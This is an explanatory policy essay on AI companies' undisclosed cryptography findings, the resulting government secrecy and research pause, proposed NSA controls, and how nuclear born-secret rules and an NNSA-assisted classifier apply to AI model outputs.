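It is unclear from the joint statement whether the two companies found the same weakness. If they found different ones, nobody is known to have rediscovered either, but there are probably more to find. The companies' searches weren't fully independent, since researchers move between laboratories and all the leading models are trained on much the same published mathematics. This overlap is little reassurance that foreign models won't find the same weaknesses, because they are trained on that mathematics too.

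The time between the two discoveries would be very useful for estimating how long the secret might last, but the companies are withholding it. As a rough guide, Britain's estimate suggests that if models as strong as the unreleased ones come out around the end of 2026, anyone may be able to download something similar by the middle of 2027. Finding a weakness and using it may still take a great deal of computing. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

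### Telling people to switch without telling them why

The agencies could warn people without describing the weaknesses because a replacement was ready. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American civilian encryption standards, had already published standards for post-quantum encryption, which is meant to resist quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI say post-quantum encryption uses different mathematics and doesn't have the same weaknesses.

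RSA is safe only if factoring large numbers is hard. Elliptic-curve encryption, the other main method in use, relies on the difficulty of working out how many times someone has repeated a step on a curve. ML-KEM, one of the new standards, hides its secret in equations with small errors added.

Suppose the secret is the pair of numbers *x* = 3 and *y* = 5, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by 17. The owner computes 2*x* + 7*y*, which leaves 7, but publishes 8. She computes 4*x* + *y*, which leaves 0, but publishes 16, which is one step below 0 when the numbers wrap around at 17. An attacker who solves the published equations with school algebra gets *x* = 4 and *y* = 0, which is wrong. With two unknowns he could try all 289 pairs, but a real key has hundreds of unknowns, and a faster way to factor numbers wouldn't help him find them.

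Defenders therefore know which encryption methods to adopt, but not which ones they most urgently need to replace. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had attended a briefing and told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. His advice was cautious, and neither the government nor the two AI companies has said which methods are weak.

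Without the missing details, a bank has to treat everything as urgent. If only RSA were weak, a bank whose software already supported elliptic curves could switch to them quickly and leave the bigger change for later. If the problem affected only digital signatures, messages that spies had already recorded might remain private. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the details, plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. They had previously expected to take several years.

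Secrecy also does little to protect information that must stay private for a long time, so for such information, warning people early matters more than hiding the method of attack. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. Suppose a hospital needs a year to switch to new encryption and its records must stay private for ten years after that. A spy could copy the records just before the switch and wait for the method to become known, so the method would have to stay secret for 11 years. With the five-year half-life from the studies of software flaws, the chance of it staying secret that long is about 22%. With a one-year half-life, the chance is one in 2,048.

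Anthropic had published a different cryptography finding on 30 November, about lattices, the many-dimensional grids behind ML-KEM and similar schemes. Within days Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, could explain its limits to the public. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, writes that the new attack would need an astronomically powerful quantum computer to threaten current systems, and that the research does not weaken schemes based on unstructured lattices. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but other experts can check her claims against the papers.

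Nobody outside the briefings could do the same for the secret discovery. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes speculation that RSA was completely broken and that banks were only days or weeks from danger. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. The NSA's urgent warning would have caused some of the alarm anyway, and publishing a method that could help break current encryption might have done far more harm than the rumours.

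The secrecy also kept experts from calming the public. On 4 December, Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert and critic of the policy, noted in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that NIST's only statement named no algorithms and that academic cryptographers had mostly said nothing. He understood that those who knew the details had promised to keep them secret. Anyone who spoke out risked losing access to further information about the biggest event in their field.

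### The pause in code-breaking research

As well as hiding these results, the Trump administration asked AI companies to pause the search for more, according to news reports on 6 and 7 December. VandeHei reported that it was unclear whether all of the companies had done so. A Reuters story in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. Its unnamed sources said Google had nearly stopped its cryptography research in November, and one said Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

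The same sources said the NSA was considering these rules:

- People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would see any significant AI-assisted code-breaking result first.
- Companies would have to limit customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption with commercial models.

The agency had shared the proposals with companies. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would be binding, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them.

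| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Two companies separately found weaknesses and reported them | Both companies say so, and British officials confirm that the discovery is valid |
| The government influenced what they disclosed | Both companies say they consulted it closely |
| The government asked for a pause in research | Unnamed sources, reported by Geo News and VandeHei |
| All three companies paused | Unnamed sources in Geo News; VandeHei calls this unclear |
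| The NSA may require clearances and a first look | Two unnamed sources in Geo News; the NSA did not respond |
| The government rejected or pulled back several models | VandeHei, who gives no details |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, didn't confirm the proposals, but he said on a podcast that the government should decide "who sees what when."

The best argument for a pause is that nobody can steal research that hasn't been done. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could take the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. If American laboratories were the only ones able to do this research, pausing it would contain the danger better than keeping the results secret.

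But the lead may be too short for that. One of Reuters's sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right and Chinese researchers kept working, the pause used up about two-thirds of the lead in this field. But those estimates cover AI ability in general, so China may be further behind or closer in code-breaking.

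A pause also keeps defenders from learning about other weaknesses. Goldwasser supports caution about disclosing discoveries, but not slowing discovery itself. This seems right for mathematics that rivals can study freely. GCHQ kept a monopoly over some mathematics for several years, so Soghoian's statement to Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math" is too strong. But a monopoly that lasts years now looks unlikely, because AI is searching in several countries at once.

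Requiring clearances would add to the delay by excluding people. One of Reuters's sources said some cryptographers from outside the United States could lose access to their own work. Companies would have to seek exemptions for foreign experts or give the research to American staff. Ordinary classification doesn't cover privately funded research, so the government would need the companies' agreement or some other legal authority to restrict it.

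The proposed first look has a milder precedent. In 1981 a study group organised by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publishing them. Authors were free to ignore the agency's advice. A compulsory first look would give the NSA much more power. Because it both breaks foreign codes and protects American systems, it could use a new weakness for spying before warning anyone. In this case it did warn people, and VandeHei says it did so sooner than the companies expected.

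VandeHei's claim about rejected models may matter more for AI safety, because he says the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. He broadly approves of how the government has handled this, though he compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". If the government rejected a model because an unusual training method made it good at attacking hospitals, and officials didn't warn other developers about the method, another company could spend months building a model with the same problem.

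### Nuclear weapons information and AI models

The born-secret rule covers nuclear weapons information no matter who produces it, so it could apply to an AI model even if nobody had given the model a secret. Suppose a user asks a chatbot about part of a nuclear weapon, and the model uses published physics to work out a correct measurement that the government has never released. On a plain reading of the Atomic Energy Act, the answer is secret as soon as the model produces it.

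The company may have no way of knowing whether the model's measurement is correct. Models often give wrong answers, and without cleared staff the company can't check it against the real one. Government experts could, but telling the company that the answer was correct would reveal the secret. Even a table of results could do this, since a tick beside question 9 would confirm the model's answer. A company therefore can't write a proper test with an answer key and run it in the ordinary way.

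The Act's most serious criminal penalties apply only to someone who intends to harm the United States or help a foreign nation, or who has reason to believe the information will be used that way. A developer that releases a model without knowing it produces weapon designs would probably escape these penalties, but would have a weaker defense if its testers had found this out. The law could therefore discourage a cautious company from testing its model at all unless the government helped. No court seems to have ruled on how the Act applies to a model's answers.

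Anthropic and NNSA, the agency in charge of American warheads, found a way to work within these limits. Starting in 2024, Anthropic made a version of its Claude model available in a Top Secret facility, where government experts could question it and judge the answers. Anthropic doesn't publish the results of these tests.

NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from an ordinary one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list is controlled but not classified, so engineers without clearances could use it to train a filter to tell the two apart. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the filter was right 96% of the time in preliminary testing. The company began using it on real conversations and said it would share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum.

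In 2025, OpenAI also installed a model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos for national security research. Scientists there can use it on classified problems without sending the information to OpenAI.

The filter protects the public without revealing weapon designs, much as DES protected its users without revealing IBM's attack. NNSA could help build it because it already knew the right answers and had staff with decades of experience judging what to keep secret. But the companies made the cryptography findings and had to explain them to the government.

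Under this arrangement, independent researchers can't check the filter against the controlled list or find out how close the tested models came to giving useful help. A university team that wanted to run the same tests on an open-weight model would need its own cleared partner. Nobody could force people who had downloaded the model to use the filter.
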